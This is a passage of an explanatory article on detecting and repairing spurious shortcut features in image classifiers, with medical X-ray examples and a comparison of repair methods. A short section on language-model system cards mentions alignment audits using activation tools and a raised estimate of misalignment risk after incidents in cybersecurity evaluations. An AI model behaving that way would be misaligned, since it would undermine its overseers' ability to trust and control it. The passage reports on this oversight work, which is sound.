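|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Yes | Only through a related record, such as image size | Only if the records list drains |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Yes | No | Only if the records list drains |
| Test at a new hospital | Yes, if it has no such marker | Probably, without naming the cause | No |
| Search for groups of errors | With enough exceptions | With enough exceptions | With enough exceptions |
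| Feature analysis | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

A sensible check would therefore start with the data audit and subgroup accuracy, which take little work for anything already recorded, and then test the model on images from a new hospital. Feature analysis is most valuable for the border and the drain, because it can suggest a cue that nobody recorded, even when every training image follows the correlation. The developer still has to find exceptions, such as patients with a drain and a healthy lung, to confirm that the cue does harm.

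Before relying on an automated detector, the developer should also run it on data without a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for medical-image encoders, includes several detectors that look for shortcuts in activations. With 512 activations per image, five of them raised a false alarm on every dataset without a shortcut. The toolkit checks whether its detectors agree, but agreement among detectors that always raise an alarm is little evidence of a shortcut. It also needs labels for the attributes it tests, so it could not test for the scanner border.

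### What developers report before release

Developers of language models describe their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs as part of its alignment assessment. Attribution graphs estimate how internal features contribute to an output.

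One finding from the audit of this model involved spurious cues. Early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using two copies of the language model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding more accurate.

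The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one prompt, the model still answered in Russian. They began to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language, and later found some.

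This shows that researchers can trace a strange behaviour to its cause in the training data by reading activations. They had already seen the behaviour, though, so the search wasn't blind. The descriptions also contain many false claims about the prompt, such as quotes that don't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several words and check them by other means.

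Release decisions that depended on internal features are harder to find. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic analyses the model's internals but attributes its decision against general release to the model's capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it based its statement about their alignment on an automated assessment of behaviour. In September 2026, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In these documents, all from one company, internal analysis helps explain faults, but the stated reasons for major conclusions are behaviour and capability.

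Regulatory clearance of a medical device is weak evidence that anyone has ruled out a shortcut. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, only 3 of 1,059 cleared AI devices in radiology had registered prospective trials, which follow patients after the study begins. Clearance through the FDA's 510(k) pathway means that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing product, which doesn't rule out a shortcut if the existing product itself relies on one, such as the presence of chest drains.

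### Five repairs under difficult conditions

Once a developer has confirmed a spurious feature, the cheapest repairs, such as SpuFix and last-layer retraining, change only the final step of the network. Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study, from April 2026, compared last-layer retraining with four other methods when data are scarce:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is last-layer retraining on equal numbers of examples from each group.
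- Group DRO gives more weight during training to groups with a high loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction of the spurious feature in the activations and gives every image the same value along it, the average for images without the feature. It then fine-tunes the later layers.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on changes in the output along that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds edited images to the training set.

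The researchers first trained a small image network, ResNet-18, from scratch on each dataset. They then tried to repair it with each method.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or metastasis | Colour cast from the hospital |
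| Follicles | Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature agreed with the label for 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split and the other had a 98% majority. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a minority group had 8 examples for training and 2 for validation. Follicles, a collection of 1,507 microscope images, kept its natural correlation.

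### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

CFKD uses the network's own mistakes to create the examples that the training set lacks. In the X-ray example, it would work like this:

1. An image generator takes an X-ray that the classifier labels "collapsed lung" and changes it as little as possible until the label switches to "healthy".
2. A teacher, ideally a radiologist, looks at the edited image and decides whether the lung now looks healthy.
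3. If the generator only erased the drain, the lung is still collapsed. The image joins the training set with its original label, as an example of a collapsed lung without a drain.
4. If the generator really changed the lung, the method discards the image.
5. The developer fine-tunes the classifier on the enlarged training set.

The method doesn't need group labels, and the teacher doesn't have to suspect the drain beforehand. It can also work when the correlation is perfect, because the generator creates the missing group. Developers can then choose between versions of the repaired network by comparing their feedback accuracy, which is the share of edits in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

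The generator has to make changes that a person can see. Following the classifier's gradients often produces faint noise that changes the predicted label without showing what the network relies on. The generator in this study therefore follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier and uses a diffusion model to keep the edited images realistic.

### Which repairs worked?

The main measure was average group accuracy, which counts each of the four groups equally. The results below are for methods given the correct group labels where they needed them. The last row is the mean of the nine results above it.

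| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | **94.5%** | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | **92.4%** | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | **79.6%** | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | **86.6%** | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | **79.1%** | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
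| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | **87.2%** | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | **81.3%** | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | **81.8%** |
| Follicles | 72.5% | **83.9%** | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

CFKD came first on six datasets and second on two. It was also the only method that clearly helped on CelebA Blond, where the spurious feature is the most complex. But large failures remained after repair. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, CFKD did better than any other method, yet it raised worst-group accuracy only from 7.3% to 51.2%.

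CFKD also had help that the table doesn't show, because Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher instead of a human. The network evaluated four edited images for each original, or about 4,000 per dataset, which would take a radiologist days. Bender also co-invented CFKD, so an independent replication would be useful.

DFR, by contrast, had an unusually hard test. It normally uses held-out images, but here it had to reuse 32 training images on every dataset except Follicles. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was too small to change the last layer much. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it raised accuracy by ten points. Its weak results on the other datasets don't contradict the earlier successes of last-layer retraining.

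On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The edited tissue images looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who could not work out what had gone wrong. A hospital could face the same problem with edited X-rays, and would need a radiologist to judge both whether the edits were realistic and which class they showed.

### When nobody has group labels

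All the methods except CFKD need to know which images contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. The labels were almost perfect for the simple squares, but there were no usable labels for CelebA Blond, because gender affects many parts of a face and the maps didn't form clear clusters.

The small minorities made this harder. In symmetric CelebA Smiling, ten unsmiling faces had an opaque watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in this group, but only six belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers tried many settings and drew the clusters by hand. They doubted that someone who didn't know the spurious feature could have got the same results.

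Some of these failures might have been useful to an auditor because they revealed possible shortcuts that nobody had planted. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped several images by a black bar that appeared only in one class, instead of by colour cast. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Neither grouping helped to label the planted feature, and the researchers did not investigate these possible shortcuts further.

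### Why two validation examples are not enough

Most repairs have settings to choose, such as which layer to change or how strong a penalty to apply. Developers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on validation data. If a minority group has only two validation examples, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Suppose that after an attempted repair, a network is right on 40% of a minority group. It has a 16% chance of getting both validation examples right. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is $1 - 0.84^{20}$, or about 97%. The search will probably turn up a network that looks repaired but is still wrong on most of the group.

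The same thing happened in the experiments. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the method changed the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it changed the sixth. With SpRAy labels on Follicles, choosing the version of RR-ClArC with the best validation score was hardly better than choosing at random. The chosen network had an average group accuracy of 68.8%, down from 72.5% before the repair.

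Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it had only a few settings to try. A developer with very few minority examples may do better to limit the search in the same way, or to put the effort into collecting more of these examples for validation.

### Repair when the correlation is perfect

Fel and colleagues tested a harder case, a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds and no exceptions to the correlation. With ordinary training, the encoder DINOv2 reached a worst-group accuracy of just 51.6% on this version.

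Fel and colleagues then added a penalty on reliance to the training loss, the same approach that later limited sycophancy in OLMo 3. The gradient version closely resembles RR-ClArC, since both penalise changes in the output along a direction that represents the spurious feature. They trained every layer of the encoder and applied the penalty at the last one. Worst-group accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version of the penalty. Applying it at an earlier layer gave 85.9% to 93.8%.

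To find the direction, they used 128 additional images of 64 birds, each shown once on a land background and once on a water background, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two backgrounds. Since the same birds appeared on both, the difference came mostly from the background. They recalculated the direction every 100 steps because training changed the activations.

Each group in the test set had 128 images, so the standard error at 95% accuracy is about two points. The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the best penalties is less certain. Attribution maps also shifted from the background to the bird, as they should after a successful repair.

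The paired images probably explain much of the difference from RR-ClArC's results. Delzer and Bender had to estimate their direction with only eight images in each minority group, and those images differed in many other ways. DINOv2 had also been extensively pretrained, while their ResNet-18 started from random weights.

Fel and colleagues didn't use the class labels of the paired birds, but they had to know that the background was the problem. The 128 images also supplied examples that broke the link between class and background, and the training set had none. With class labels for the paired birds, a developer could have refitted the last layer instead.

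Pairs like these are easy to make when the images are composites. A hospital can't take images of the same chest with and without a drain and keep everything else the same, because the drain is there to re-expand the lung. In their drain study, Fel and colleagues instead compared different patients with the same diagnosis. An image editor could also be used to remove the drain, but a radiologist would then have to check that the edit left the lung unchanged.

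A detector used as a training signal may stop being reliable, so the repaired model needs a new check. For the X-ray classifier, this check should use exceptions that were not involved in finding the direction or choosing the settings.
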